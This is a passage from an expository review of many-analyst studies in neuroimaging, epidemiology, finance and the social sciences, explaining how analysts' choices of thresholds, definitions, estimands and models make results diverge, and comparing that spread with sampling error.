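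| 3 | Ventral striatum rises with gains, small-loss group | 22.9% | 74.3% | 88.1% |
| 4 | Ventral striatum rises with gains, equal-loss group | 32.9% | 78.9% | 88.2% |
| 5 | Prefrontal cortex falls with losses, small-loss group | 84.3% | 95.2% | 68.6% |
| 6 | Prefrontal cortex falls with losses, equal-loss group | 32.9% | 80.5% | 68.5% |
| 7 | Amygdala rises with losses, small-loss group | 5.7% | 7.3% | 56.3% |
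| 8 | Amygdala rises with losses, equal-loss group | 5.7% | 27.4% | 58.4% |
| 9 | Amygdala rises more with losses in the equal-loss group | 5.7% | 18.8% | 47.6% |

The teams largely agreed on hypothesis 5 and on the three about the amygdala. On each of the other five, between 21% and 37% of teams answered yes. On average across all nine hypotheses, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority. Two teams picked at random would give opposite answers about 30% of the time overall and about 41% of the time on the five with less agreement, compared with 50% if every team had tossed a coin.

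The teams did not expect this disagreement. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated how similar they thought each of their answers was to the other teams' answers. The median rating was 7 or 8 for every hypothesis, including the first, on which 37% of teams gave one answer and 63% gave the other.

The prediction markets measured such expectations. About six weeks after the teams had submitted their answers, 83 team members and 65 outside researchers each received tokens worth $50. The two groups bet in separate markets on the share of teams that had said yes to each hypothesis. The average share was 28%, compared with predictions of 60% in the team members' market and 69% in the outsiders' market.

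Team members' forecasts ranked the nine hypotheses by support in almost the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.96, against 0.55 for outsiders. But nearly all the team members' forecasts were too high. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues ruled out selective trading by teams that had found effects as the cause, because on eight of the nine hypotheses the traders' own teams had said yes slightly less often than the teams as a whole. Traders who rated themselves as experts in brain imaging earned no more than the others. With only nine hypotheses, these comparisons are rough, but they give little reason to think that experts can tell how much their colleagues would agree without running the experiment.

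### Similar maps, opposite verdicts

Each team also submitted the brain maps behind its answers, so the teams can be compared both before and after the final yes-or-no decision. The unthresholded map gives every voxel a z value, a number that expresses how strong the evidence for an effect is. The thresholded map keeps only the voxels that passed the team's cut-off.

The unthresholded maps agreed moderately well. The average correlation between two teams' maps ranged from 0.18 to 0.52, depending on the hypothesis. Most teams belonged to a large cluster with much more similar maps, whose average correlation was between 0.44 and 0.85. The thresholded maps overlapped very little. Among voxels that at least one team in a pair marked as active, the median overlap between teams was between 0% and 6%. For hypothesis 6, 25 teams submitted a map with no active voxels, while another team's map had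 72,732.

Teams with similar maps also reached different verdicts. For hypothesis 1, the main cluster contained 50 teams whose maps had an average correlation of 0.67, yet 38% of them said yes to the hypothesis and 62% said no.

A threshold can turn a small difference between analyses into opposite conclusions, but only when the evidence lies close to it. In an invented example, Team B's strongest voxel in the prefrontal cortex has a z value of 2.8. Team A blurs its images a little more, which makes all its values 20% higher, so its strongest voxel has a value of about 3.4. The two maps have a correlation of exactly 1, because correlation ignores overall scale. With a cut-off of 3.1, which corresponds to a false-positive rate of about one in a thousand per voxel, Team A reports an effect and Team B reports none. Both teams would have reported an effect with a cut-off of 2.5, and neither would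 have with a cut-off of 4.

Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues tested whether a shared cut-off would have made the teams' answers agree. They took 64 teams' unthresholded maps and applied the same cut-off rule and the same definition of each brain region to all of them, counting a map as a yes if it had at least one active voxel in the region. They did this with two rules. The fixed rule used the one-in-a-thousand cut-off and required clusters of more than ten voxels. The adaptive rule set a cut-off for each map so that false positives should make up no more than 5% of the voxels it marked.

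| Share of teams with a yes | Teams' own rules | Fixed rule for all | Adaptive rule for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 37% | 73% | 59% |
| Hypothesis 2 | 21% | 39% | 77% |
| Hypothesis 3 | 23% | 16% | 34% |
| Hypothesis 4 | 33% | 23% | 61% |
| Hypothesis 5 | 84% | 91% | 86% |
| Hypothesis 6 | 33% | 56% | 36% |
| Average minority, all nine | 20% | 19% | 25% |

The answer depends heavily on the choice of rule. On hypothesis 2, a clear majority of teams says no under the fixed rule and yes under the adaptive one. But under either rule the teams disagree about as much as they did before, because their maps already differed in strength and still fall on both sides of a shared threshold. For hypothesis 6, the maps also differed in pattern. In the main cluster of 47 teams, 17% said yes, compared with 83% in a separate cluster of 12 teams.

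Teams also had to decide, late in the analysis, how to define each region. This choice was especially open for the prefrontal area in question, which has no agreed anatomical boundary. Some teams used a brain atlas, some used a database of published results, and others judged the map by eye. Two teams with identical thresholded maps could have given different answers just because they defined the region differently. But a shared definition did not make the teams agree either, so differing definitions can't have been the main cause of the disagreement.

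The same thing can happen at the 45% threshold in the invented AI evaluation. If two teams get scores of 44% and 46% but publish only "pass" and "fail", readers can't tell whether the scores were close or far apart.

Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues recovered some of the information lost in the teams' yes/no verdicts by pooling the 64 unthresholded maps for each hypothesis, adjusting for the maps all coming from the same scans. The pooled maps supported hypotheses 2, 4, 5 and 6, although most teams had said no to three of these. The support was sometimes weak. For hypothesis 2, only 7 of the 3,402 voxels in the region passed the threshold, so the pooled result was barely a "yes". Nobody knows which of the nine hypotheses are true, and the pooled map could be wrong wherever most teams made the same questionable choice.

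### Which choices made a yes more likely

Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues next looked for features of the pipelines associated with more positive answers. The hypothesis a team was testing mattered far more than anything else, much as the endpoint did in the microarray project MAQC-II. On a rough measure of variation explained, the value for the hypothesis was 0.35, and no feature of the analysis had a value above 0.04.

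The strongest of these features was the smoothness of the final map, meaning how gradually its values change from one voxel to the next. Teams with smoother maps answered yes more often. Smoothness ranged from 2.5 to 21.3 millimetres by the standard measure. It depends partly on how much a team deliberately blurs its images, but that amount alone did not predict the answers. Other steps also change the smoothness, including how the team models head movement. A team could therefore make a positive answer more likely through decisions it never thought of as affecting smoothness.

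Software and the method of correcting for the number of voxels also seemed to matter, but with only 70 teams, their effects remain uncertain. The odds of a yes were 6.7 times as high for teams that used the software package FSL as for teams that used another package, SPM. Teams that made the correction with formulas based on assumed distributions said yes more often than teams that used resampling. When the organisers checked these results by repeatedly drawing new samples from the 70 teams, only the effect of smoothness held up consistently.

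About half the teams used images that the organisers had preprocessed, and they did not answer yes significantly more or less often than the other teams. Differences in preprocessing could still have made the answers more varied, because the comparison looked only at the average answer.

Some of the variation came from mistakes. For hypotheses 1 and 3, seven teams produced maps that were roughly the reverse of everyone else's. Four used a model that did not properly separate the effect of a larger gain from the effect of doing the task at all. The brain's value regions become less active during the task, so mixing the two effects reversed the sign. Two other teams included several overlapping measures of gain in one model, which changed the meaning of the estimate they reported. The seventh team's records were not detailed enough to identify the cause. After the project ended, three teams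 withdrew five of their positive answers. The published counts still include them because the prediction markets had already paid out on that basis.

Germani, Fromont and colleagues (2025) took the multiverse approach in *HCP Multi-Pipeline*. They released the results of running 24 typical fMRI pipelines on scans of 1,080 people making simple movements, including results for 1,000 groups of 50 people. Five years after NARPS, they still described the root causes of analytical variability as an open question.

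Simulated scans let researchers check analyses against a known correct result, which real scans lack. In *Reproducibility of findings in modern PET neuroimaging*, Veronese, Rizzo and colleagues (2021) gave teams a simulated dataset for positron emission tomography, which images the brain with a radioactive tracer. They concluded that the choice of method could change the findings, even though a simulation leaves analysts fewer decisions than a real study.

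### Thirty-eight analyses of light shone through the scalp

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) measures brain activity by shining near-infrared light through the scalp. Detectors on the head pick up the light that returns, which is used to calculate changes in the blood's haemoglobin. The equipment is portable and fairly cheap, and it works with infants who could not lie still in a scanner. But hair and skin affect the signal, and the field has no standard way to analyse it.

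Yücel, Luke and colleagues (2025), in *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, gave the global fNIRS community two datasets. Of the 223 researchers who registered, 102 submitted a total of 38 analyses, eight by individuals and 30 by groups. The organisers described the experiments and listed the hypotheses, but left the choice of methods to the teams. Unlike NARPS, the study included several hypotheses that earlier research had more or less settled, so the teams' results could be partly checked against earlier findings.

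In the first dataset, people listened to speech, noise or silence, and the teams tested seven hypotheses about the group as a whole. Of the teams that tested each hypothesis, 81% found that speech activates the left auditory cortex and 58% found that it does so more than noise, both as expected. Silence should not activate the visual cortex, and 80% said that it didn't. For the four hypotheses with weaker support in the literature, most teams found no effect, although Yücel and colleagues had expected all four to be true.

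Yücel and colleagues summarise the group-level results as nearly 80% of teams agreeing. This is about the same amount of agreement as in NARPS, though it sounds much better because NARPS is usually summarised as 20% of teams differing from the majority. Neither figure is very informative by itself, because it depends on how many easy questions the organisers include.

In the second dataset, ten people tapped their fingers, and the teams had to judge each person's data separately. Tapping with one hand should activate the motor cortex on the opposite side of the brain. Yücel and colleagues grouped the people by how clearly the signal stood out from the noise, and compared how often teams gave the expected answer for each group.

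| Hypothesis | Six people with clear signals | Four people with noisy signals |
|---|---|---|
| Two seconds of left-hand tapping activates the motor cortex | 52% | 31% |
| The same, with both hands' trials combined | 58% | 41% |
| The same, with three-second trials added | 59% | 47% |
| Three seconds of tapping produces a larger response than two | 21% | 24% |

Clearer signals and more trials both raised the share of expected answers for the first three hypotheses. The fourth was a weaker prediction to begin with. These percentages measure how often teams gave the expected answer, which is different from how often they agreed with each other. For each of the ten people, more than 60% of the teams gave the same answer on the first hypothesis. Yet on average only 44% gave the expected answer, so for some people most teams must have agreed that there was no response when there very probably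 was one. This can happen when none of the teams has enough data to see an effect.

As in NARPS, no two pipelines were the same. Most teams discarded channels with poor signals, but they used different measures of quality, and some judged it by eye. About 79% estimated the brain's response with a general linear model, which fits an assumed shape of response to the whole recording, while 20% averaged the signal over repeated trials. Only 48% reported correcting for the number of tests they ran. Nearly a third kept the software's default settings in three or more steps.

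Yücel and colleagues tested whether particular analysis choices predicted each of the 47 answers the teams had to give (seven for the group and forty for individuals). Averaging instead of modelling made a significant difference for nine answers, and analysing single channels instead of whole regions also made a significant difference for nine. Judging channel quality by eye did so for four. Chance alone would produce two or three significant results in 47 tests, so nine suggests a real influence, but none of these results remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The data also can't fully separate the effects of the choices, because the choices were related. For example, whether a team averaged or modelled was related to how it discarded channels and whether it corrected for multiple tests.

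More experienced teams seemed to agree with each other somewhat more. Teams rated their confidence in their own analysis skills, and this confidence rose with years of fNIRS work. Yücel and colleagues measured agreement between two teams with the Sørensen-Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of hypotheses both teams supported, divided by the total number of yes answers the two teams gave. On the group-level hypotheses, it averaged 0.61 among confident teams and 0.50 among less confident ones. On the individual-level hypotheses, there was no significant difference, and the less confident teams agreed slightly more. The p-value of 0.015 for the group-level difference overstates the evidence, because the test treats every pair of teams as a separate observation, although each team appears in many pairs.

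### Nine attempts to rebuild one group of patients

Research on medical records starts with a cohort, the group of patients whose records meet a study's entry conditions. A published article normally describes these conditions in a paragraph or two. In *Reproducible variability*, Ostropolets and colleagues (2023) asked nine teams of experienced researchers to rebuild the cohort of a published study from such a description.

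The teams had far less freedom than those in NARPS. The organisers gave them the medical codes for every diagnosis and drug, as well as the software for defining the cohort, and then ran each team's definition on the same database. The teams only had to decide how to turn the written conditions into exact rules, but even that left room for disagreement. For a hypothetical condition such as "diagnosed in the year before treatment", one analyst might accept a single diagnosis code from any doctor, while another might require two. They might also disagree about whether a diagnosis made on the first day of treatment counts, and whether the patient's records have to cover the whole year.

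The organisers' reference cohort contained 6,196 patients. The teams' cohorts ranged from 2,159 to 63,619 patients, so the largest was 29 times the size of the smallest. On average, a team fully matched the reference on only four of the ten entry conditions. The median overlap between a team's patients and the reference cohort was 9.4%.

The teams had not yet estimated anything, but any results they went on to calculate would have been for largely different people. The reference cohort is itself only one reading of the description, but the size of the differences does not depend on treating it as correct.

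### Does marriage protect the heart?

Kowall, Ahrenfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, examined whether marital status influences the rate of new cases of cardiovascular disease, and carried the analysis through to an estimate. They compared people who had never married with married people who lived with their partner. The data came from the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe, which has interviewed older people in 28 European countries and Israel about every two years since 2004.

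The organisers invited 28 professors, nearly all in Germany, to take part or nominate someone from their staff, and offered €3,000 and co-authorship for a complete analysis. This produced 16 analyses, including two from the organisers' own institute. Most teams had only one member. Each team could choose its own sample, definitions, adjustments and statistical model, within a fixed set of survey waves.

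The estimates ranged from 0.72 to 1.31, meaning that people who never married had anywhere from a 28% lower to a 31% higher risk than married people. The smallest analysis used 15,592 people and the largest used 336,914 observations, many of them repeated interviews with the same people.

Most of this range comes from the choice between longitudinal and cross-sectional analysis. Ten analyses were strictly longitudinal, meaning they followed people who initially had no heart disease or stroke to see who developed either. Their estimates ran from 0.95 to 1.31. The other six were wholly or partly cross-sectional, counting everyone who reported having had either by the time of an interview, and their estimates ran from 0.72 to 1.02.

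One team compared a cross-sectional and a longitudinal design, keeping the same definitions, adjustments (for age, sex and education) and statistical model. The relative risk was 0.76 (95% interval 0.66 to 0.88) in the cross-sectional version and 1.10 (0.97 to 1.26) in the longitudinal version. The cross-sectional result was still 0.76 when the team included only people with later interviews, so leaving people without later interviews out of the longitudinal sample does not explain the difference.

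Kowall and colleagues think the reason is survival. Never-married men are more likely than married men to die after a heart attack or stroke, so surveys of living men miss more of their cases. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 men in each group have a heart attack. If 80 of the married men survive it but only 60 of the never-married men do, a later survey finds 80 cases among 980 married men and 60 among 960 never-married men. The never-married men then appear to have 23% less heart disease, even though both groups had the same risk of a heart attack.

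The choice of adjustment variables and definitions, which epidemiologists usually argue about, made much less difference. The 16 analyses used 14 different sets of adjustment variables. Two analyses adjusted for nothing, and one adjusted for eleven variables. Eight included no reason for the selection, three based it on causal diagrams that differed from one another, and another based it on gut feeling. When Kowall and colleagues ran one longitudinal analysis with every set in turn, the relative risk only ranged from 1.10 to 1.16. Ten combinations of definitions for the disease and for marital status gave results from 1.10 to 1.23.

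These checks probably understate the effect of the smaller choices. They changed one or two things at a time, and the comparison of adjustment sets used data with missing answers filled in, which kept everyone in the sample. Most of the actual analysts dropped people with missing answers, so adjusting for more variables also removed more people. One team reported 0.89 with one statistical model and 1.18 with another, but its second analysis also used a different sample, with 1,262 cases instead of 20,371, so the choice of model may not explain the difference.

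The organisers meant the word "incidence" to rule out cross-sectional analyses, and they concede that the question should have been stricter. They say that cross-sectional and longitudinal analyses have different estimands, and that the analyses sharing an estimand gave fairly similar results. The three longitudinal analyses that followed only the people recruited in the first wave gave 1.12, 1.19 and 1.31. Whether differences caused by the choice of estimand should count as disagreement between analysts is disputed.

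### The stages where the teams diverged

In both studies of patient data, most of the disagreement came from how teams defined the cases. This is certain for Ostropolets and colleagues, who left only that step open to the teams. In the marital-status study, the decisive choice was whether to count existing cases or only new ones. The evidence for this is unusually good because one team changed only that choice.

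Brain imaging gives a less definite answer. In NARPS, thresholding produced opposite verdicts by turning a scale into a yes or no, but the teams' results already differed before that step because of both preprocessing and modelling. The evidence on smoothness points to both, while the reversed maps came from modelling alone. For fNIRS, the best guess is that the differences came from modelling, particularly the choice between averaging trials and fitting a response. The handling of poor signals is a second candidate. Neither explanation has firm statistical support.

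It is easy to standardise a stage of the analysis that isn't the main source of disagreement. Applying a shared threshold did not reduce disagreement among the NARPS teams, and nine teams using the same medical codes still assembled nine different groups of patients. Even if Kowall and colleagues had prescribed a single set of adjustment variables, they would still have received estimates above and below 1.

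## Larger studies compare the spread with sampling error, 2021 to 2026

Researchers can judge how much analysts disagree by comparing the spread of their estimates with the sampling error they already report. In 2021 Nick Huntington-Klein and colleagues, who ran a many-analyst study in applied microeconomics, introduced a ratio that divides the standard deviation of the estimates across analysts by the average standard error the analysts report. If the two sources of error are independent, a ratio of 0.1 means that an interval covering both would be only 0.5% wider than one covering sampling error alone. A ratio of 1 makes it 41% wider, and a ratio of 3 makes it more than three times as wide. The 29 analyst teams in the football study had a ratio of about 1.

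### 164 teams and 17 years of trades

Menkveld and colleagues call the spread between teams the "nonstandard error", by analogy with the standard error, which describes how much an estimate would vary from one sample to another. They argue that results can vary with how researchers turn data into evidence as well as with which sample is drawn.

The exchange operator Deutsche Börse supplied 17 years of trades in EuroStoxx 50 futures, contracts whose value follows an index of 50 large companies in the euro area. A summary by CXO Advisory, an investment research site, puts the dataset at 720 million trade records and lists the six quantities whose average yearly percentage change the teams had to estimate:

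- the efficiency of the market
- the realised bid-ask spread, a measure of what it costs to trade immediately
- clients' share of the total trading volume
- the realised spread on clients' orders
- the share of clients' orders that were market orders, which execute at once at the best available price
- clients' gross trading revenue

Some of these are close to simple counts, but trading records have no column for market efficiency, so each team had to choose how to measure it. Gao and Xiao (2026) report in *When AI Analysts Disagree* that the project involved 343 researchers and the equivalent of 27 years of work.

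The nonstandard error was about as large as the standard error. The Stockholm School of Economics reports in *New publication* that the teams' results on all six hypotheses ranged from statistically significant in one direction to statistically significant in the other. The participants had expected less disagreement, as had the brain-imaging teams in NARPS.

The effect of a spread "about as large" as the standard error depends on how the spread is measured. If the interquartile range equals the standard error, the standard deviation is 0.74 standard errors, and an interval covering both sources of error would be 24% wider than the ordinary one. If the standard deviation equals the standard error, the interval would be 41% wider. The ordinary interval is too narrow in both cases, but not by enough to badly mislead a reader about the total uncertainty.

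Gao and Xiao report that the teams first worked independently, then revised their analyses after written comments from peers, and again after seeing the five best-rated reports. The nonstandard error fell significantly with this feedback. Some of the fall is probably a real improvement, since reviewers catch mistakes and point out better methods. But teams may also have adopted the methods in the five reports because they were highly rated. The estimates would then move closer together whether or not those methods were right, and they would no longer be independent. The spread before feedback is the better guide to how much the choice of team matters when one team publishes alone.

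It is less clear whether better teams agree more. The published abstract reports smaller nonstandard errors for research that was more reproducible or rated more highly by peers, but an earlier version described these associations as weak. In the football study, quality ratings were almost unrelated to the results.

### Putting several studies on one scale

*Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) collected many-analyst studies in the social sciences and expressed the spread of their results as a single factor, H. This factor compares the standard error, σ, with τ, the standard deviation of the results that different analyses would give without sampling error.

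H = √[(σ² + τ²) / σ²]

H is the factor by which the standard error must be multiplied to also cover the choice of analysis. It is 1 if the choice makes no difference and 1.41 if τ equals σ.

Three papers gave an estimate and a standard error for every analyst in the same units. Across the five hypotheses they tested, H ranged from 1.72 to 12.69, with a median of 4.08. These values imply that τ was 1.4 to 12.7 times as large as σ, a much higher ratio than in finance.

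The value of 12.69 comes from the football study. Most of it is due to two teams that reported unusual standard errors, and without them H falls to 2.72. That is still well above the 1.41 that a ratio of 1 would give, probably because the method, a random-effects meta-analysis, gives more weight to teams that report small standard errors. This makes the σ in the formula smaller than a typical team's standard error, so the ratio is larger. The ratio therefore depends on an analyst's choice, and the median of 4.08 is only a rough indication from five hypotheses.

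Another problem biases the figures downward instead. The meta-analysis assumes that every estimate comes from its own sample, but the teams all used the same data. Suppose the standard error is 4 and the teams' estimates have a standard deviation of 5. With separate samples, sampling error alone would add a variance of 16 to the spread, so the method subtracts 16 from the observed variance of 25, which gives a τ of 3 and an H of 1.25. But if the teams share all of their sampling error, it adds nothing to the differences between their estimates, so the true τ is 5 and H is 1.60.

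Holzmeister and colleagues applied the same measure to two other kinds of variation. In 70 comparisons where laboratories repeated the same experiment and analysis with different groups of people, the median H was 1.08. In 11 comparisons where researchers tested the same hypothesis on people from the same population but with different experimental designs, the median was 3.36. Replacing the participants changed the results much less than replacing the design or the analyst. However, the participants were mostly university students in Western countries, so the groups may have been unusually similar.

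An H of 2 undermines a significance test. The usual test calls a result significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens by chance 5% of the time when there is no effect. If H is 2, the real uncertainty is twice the standard error, so the same cut-off is only 0.98 standard deviations from zero, and chance produces a significant result 33% of the time. Holzmeister and colleagues give an example in which 30% of tested hypotheses are true and the studies have a 90% chance of detecting a true effect. A significant result then has an 88.5% chance of being true if H is 1, and 49.2% if H is 2.

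They say that a conservative reading of their estimates would roughly double the standard error of a typical study, but they decline to recommend a fixed multiplier because the evidence comes from so few studies. That caution seems right, because the finance project, which is not among the three papers they used, points to a smaller correction.

### Seventy-three teams and 166 coded decisions

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) tried to explain the spread in results by recording what every team did. They asked 73 teams, with 161 members in total, whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Most members were sociologists or political scientists, and 83% had taught data analysis.

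The data came from International Social Survey Programme waves between 1985 and 2016, which asked people in 31 countries six questions about what the government should provide, such as pensions, health care and help for the unemployed. The organisers added each country's immigrant stock (immigrants as a percentage of the population) and flow (the change in that stock). Each team first reproduced a well-known published analysis of part of the data, then designed its own test and submitted a plan before running it. Everyone who finished became a co-author whatever they found, so nobody needed a striking result to earn authorship.

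Most teams ran a separate model for each survey question and each measure of immigration. The 71 teams produced 1,253 estimates, and no two models were identical. With each team weighted equally, just over half of the estimates did not differ significantly from zero. A quarter were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, and 16.9% were significantly positive.

These shares allow a rough comparison with sampling error. If sampling error were the only source of variation, the estimates divided by their standard errors would have a standard deviation of 1. A bell curve with a quarter of its values below −1.96 and 16.9% above 1.96 has a standard deviation of about 2.4. Part of the excess may reflect real differences, because immigration could affect support for pensions differently from support for the unemployed, and a country's stock of immigrants could matter differently from the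 flow. But the excess is too large to take the ordinary confidence intervals at face value.

Breznau and colleagues then listed 166 decisions behind the teams' models, including which countries and years a team used, how it treated the survey answers, which other variables it adjusted for and how it accounted for similarities among people in the same country. For convenience, the list also included characteristics of the teams, such as their expertise, software and beliefs about immigration. Breznau and colleagues kept the 107 items shared by at least three teams and set aside the other 59, because the effect of a choice made by only one or two teams can't be separated from the effects of everything else those teams did.

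The organisers then tested how well the 107 items predicted the results. They added the items to a regression in groups and kept only those that explained enough extra variance to justify the added complexity. The final model had 18 variables.

| What varied | Share left unexplained |
|---|---|
| All numerical estimates | 95.2% |
| Numerical estimates, differences between teams only | 82.4% |
| Teams' conclusions about the hypothesis | 80.1% |

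The design decisions explained 2.6% of the variance in all the estimates, and the researchers' characteristics explained at most 1.2%. Neither expertise nor prior attitudes were significantly associated with the results, though a later reanalysis of the same data reached a different conclusion about ideology.

People usually quote the 95.2% figure, but it includes differences between the models that a single team ran. The 82.4% figure is more relevant to disagreement between analysts.

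"Unexplained" here means that a short list of decisions, each with its own fixed effect, did not predict the results of 71 teams. The results are not random, because each estimate follows from a team's code and data. The organisers reran the code, so given enough time, anyone could change one team's analysis step by step until its result matched another's. A list of separate effects can fail to predict the results when the effect of one decision depends on another. The invented example below shows the estimated effect of immigration under two choices.

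| | All countries | Western Europe only |
|---|---|---|
| Question about pensions | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Question about jobs | −0.1 | +0.1 |

Each row and each column averages zero. A regression that gives each choice its own effect therefore explains 0% of the variance, even though the two choices together determine every estimate.

Something similar seems to have happened in the real data. The organisers also computed a multiverse of 2,304 simulated models, in which 23 decisions explained just over 16% of the variance. A computer generated each model from listed choices, so there were no unrecorded habits or mistakes. If only the 23 decisions varied, the other 84% must come from how the choices combine.

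Breznau and colleagues looked for combinations of choices that mattered. The 107 items form thousands of pairs, of which 2,637 were usable. But there were only 87 team-level cases (some teams counted twice because they treated stock and flow as separate tests), so each regression could include only about seven pairs. They tried more than a million regressions on random selections of pairs, and none explained more than their main models. This is a weak test, since the decisive combinations may involve three or four choices, or choices that only one team made.

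They conclude that unpredictable variation between researchers is a fundamental feature of science. The regression supports only a weaker claim, that nobody could have forecast a team's result from a description of its main choices. Reading a paper's methods section is therefore unlikely to be enough to correct its estimate. But a study with ten times as many teams, or one in which the organisers assign the choices, might explain far more of the variation.

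The teams could revise their work at any point, even after seeing everyone else's results. None chose to, although some results changed when the organisers found coding mistakes. So the fall in spread that Menkveld and colleagues observed may depend on making revision part of the project and giving each team its own comments.

### One claim from each of 100 published studies

People who organise many-analyst studies may pick questions on which analysts are especially likely to disagree. If so, the ratios above are worst cases. Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, dealt with this by drawing their studies at random. (The two lead authors had also led the 2021 guidance on reporting such projects.)

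Aczel and colleagues drew their studies from a stratified random sample of 600 articles, which an earlier project called SCORE had taken from about 30,000 articles published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018. They worked through the sample until they had 100 studies with usable data and a claim that matched a single statistical result, dropping any study whose original result SCORE had tried and failed to reproduce. The 100 are therefore likely to be better documented than the average article, which should make them look more robust than the literature as a whole.

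At least five people reanalysed each study, each working alone. The 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses. They chose studies that suited their expertise and received the data, the claim and the original article. The organisers had considered hiding the original methods but decided against it, because many articles mix theory and method too closely to remove one without damaging the other. Seeing the published analysis may have drawn some analysts towards it, while others may have wanted to find something new.

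Every analyst had two tasks. In the first, they could run as many analyses as they liked but had to reach one conclusion about whether the data supported the claim. In the second, they had to produce one statistical result to compare with one result in the article. The organisers sometimes added instructions for the second task, such as to use a particular part of the data, so that both results referred to the same thing.

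To compare the estimates, the organisers converted them to Cohen's d, which for two groups is the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. The median d in the original articles was 0.43, a little less than half a standard deviation. The organisers had decided in advance to count a reanalysis as matching the original if the two estimates were within 0.05 of each other. They also tried a tolerance of 0.20.

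| | Share of reanalyses that matched the original | Share of studies in which every reanalysis matched |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate within 0.05 | 34% | 5% |
| Estimate within 0.20 | 57% | 23% |
| Same conclusion | 74% | 34% |

The share of matching estimates and the share of studies whose conclusion every analyst supported are both 34% by coincidence. The rows for estimates cover the 396 reanalyses and 95 studies for which the conversion was possible. Nearly all the reanalyses that did not reach the original conclusion found no effect or were inconclusive. Only 2% of the 504 reanalyses found an effect in the opposite direction.

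Disagreement was concentrated in some of the studies. If every reanalysis had the same 74% chance of supporting the original claim, all five would support it in about 22% of studies. The actual share was 34%, so some claims hold under almost any reasonable analysis, while others depend on which analysis is chosen.

A tolerance of 0.05 is strict for small studies. With two groups of equal size, the standard error of d is roughly 2 divided by the square root of the number of participants. For 200 people that is 0.14, so two estimates can differ by more than 0.05 but still by much less than the sampling error. The standard error falls to 0.05 only with about 1,600 people. The 34% therefore does not show that the choice of analyst usually matters more than the choice of sample. But Aczel and colleagues found that matches were about as common in large studies as in small ones. Since sampling error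 shrinks as samples grow, the analyst's share of the total uncertainty should be greater in larger studies, as the model in *Nonstandard Errors* implies.

The reanalyses also tended to give smaller effects. The median d fell from 0.43 in the original articles to 0.35, and the mean from 0.73 to 0.49. The original authors may have favoured analyses that gave larger effects, the reanalysts may have favoured ones that gave smaller effects, or both. Selection could also produce this pattern, because all the claims came from statistically significant results, which on average overestimate effects. Aczel and colleagues expect that preregistration would reduce this shift but do little about the spread, which agrees with what Silberzahn and colleagues argued about the football teams.

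The feature most clearly associated with robustness was whether the study was an experiment.

| | Experiments | Observational studies |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates within 0.05 of the original | 44% | 28% |
| Reanalyses with the same conclusion | 82% | 69% |
| Studies in which every conclusion matched | 47% | 27% |

This makes sense, because assigning people to groups at random settles many questions that an observational study leaves to the analyst, such as which other variables to adjust for. Even so, more than half of the estimates from experiments missed the narrow tolerance. The academic field mattered less, with the share of estimates that matched ranging from 29% to 39% across economics, political science and psychology. Part of that difference may come from how often each field runs experiments.

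Analysts who rated their own statistical expertise highly were no more likely to agree with the original articles, though few rated it low. Peer evaluators judged some of the analyses. Among those they considered acceptable, 84% of the medium-quality analyses supported the original claim, compared with 73% of the high-quality ones. The medium-quality group had only 25 analyses, so that gap could easily be due to chance. These comparisons are exploratory, and Aczel and colleagues ran no significance tests on them.

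### Agreement on an estimate, on significance and on a conclusion

The results for the 100 studies differ so much from row to row because agreeing on a number is different from agreeing on a conclusion. Judging by the order of the studies in the project's charts, two of them switch ranks depending on the measure.

| | Estimates within 0.05 of the original | Reanalyses with the same conclusion |
|---|---|---|
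| Study 83 | none | all |
| Study 92 | all | three in five |

Study 92 is among the most robust in the sample by the first measure but below average by the second. Study 83 is among the least robust by the first measure and among the most robust by the second. Effect size probably explains this. Study 83 had one of the largest original effects, so an estimate could move by much more than 0.05 and still clearly show an effect. Study 92 had one of the smallest, so estimates could all lie within 0.05 of the original while the analysts disagreed about whether there was an effect at all. The analysts also had more freedom in drawing conclusions than in producing estimates.

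Agreement on significance also depends on each analyst's standard error. The football teams' estimates were mostly close together, but 69% of the teams found a significant effect and 31% did not, and 78% of the analysts later endorsed the same conclusion. A reader could describe the project as a success or a failure depending on which figure they quoted.

A conclusion also depends on what an analyst thinks the data can show. The teams that studied immigration reached 89 conclusions. Of these, 54 (61%) rejected the hypothesis, 23 (26%) supported it and 12 (13%) were that the data could not test it. (The article prints 28.5% for the 23, apparently by mistake.) About a quarter of the estimates were significantly negative, but the similarity to the 26% does not mean that teams' conclusions matched their own estimates. The share of a team's own tests that backed its conclusion explained at most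 about a third of the variation in conclusions. Some teams with mixed results said that the hypothesis had failed, while others could say from similar results that it had not had a fair test. The organisers let each team decide what counted as support, and "reject" could mean anything from evidence of no effect to an inconclusive result.

For an AI evaluation, the corresponding measures would be the score, whether it is significantly above a threshold, and whether the team concludes that the model needs stronger safeguards. Only the scores, with their standard errors, let readers compare the spread across analysts with sampling error.

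## Whether the spread comes from vague questions, errors or bias

Researchers who agree that analysts' results vary still disagree about why. One possible cause is ambiguity, where teams understand the question differently and so estimate different quantities. Another is error, where a team does something it did not intend or uses a method that cannot answer its question. A third is defensible difference, where competent teams try to estimate the same quantity, make no mistakes and still make different analytic choices.

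Ambiguity, errors and defensible differences could all occur in the invented hacking evaluation. An ambiguous question could lead one team to report pass@5 and another to report how often a single attempt succeeds. A parser that misses the secret string whenever the model prints it in capitals is an error. Teams could defensibly differ on whether to count crashed runs as failures. Organisers can reduce ambiguity by stating the question more precisely, and errors by checking the work, but neither step removes defensible differences. Bias can add to any of these, because a team's prior views may lead it to favour one reading or method, or make it slow to notice a mistake that produced a welcome result.

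### Four readings of the football question

In their 2021 reanalysis, Auspurg and Brüderl argue that the football teams disagreed mainly because the organisers had asked a vague question. They found at least four readings of it in the teams' reports:

- Description: do darker-skinned players get more red cards, for whatever reason? This calls for a simple comparison with no adjustments.
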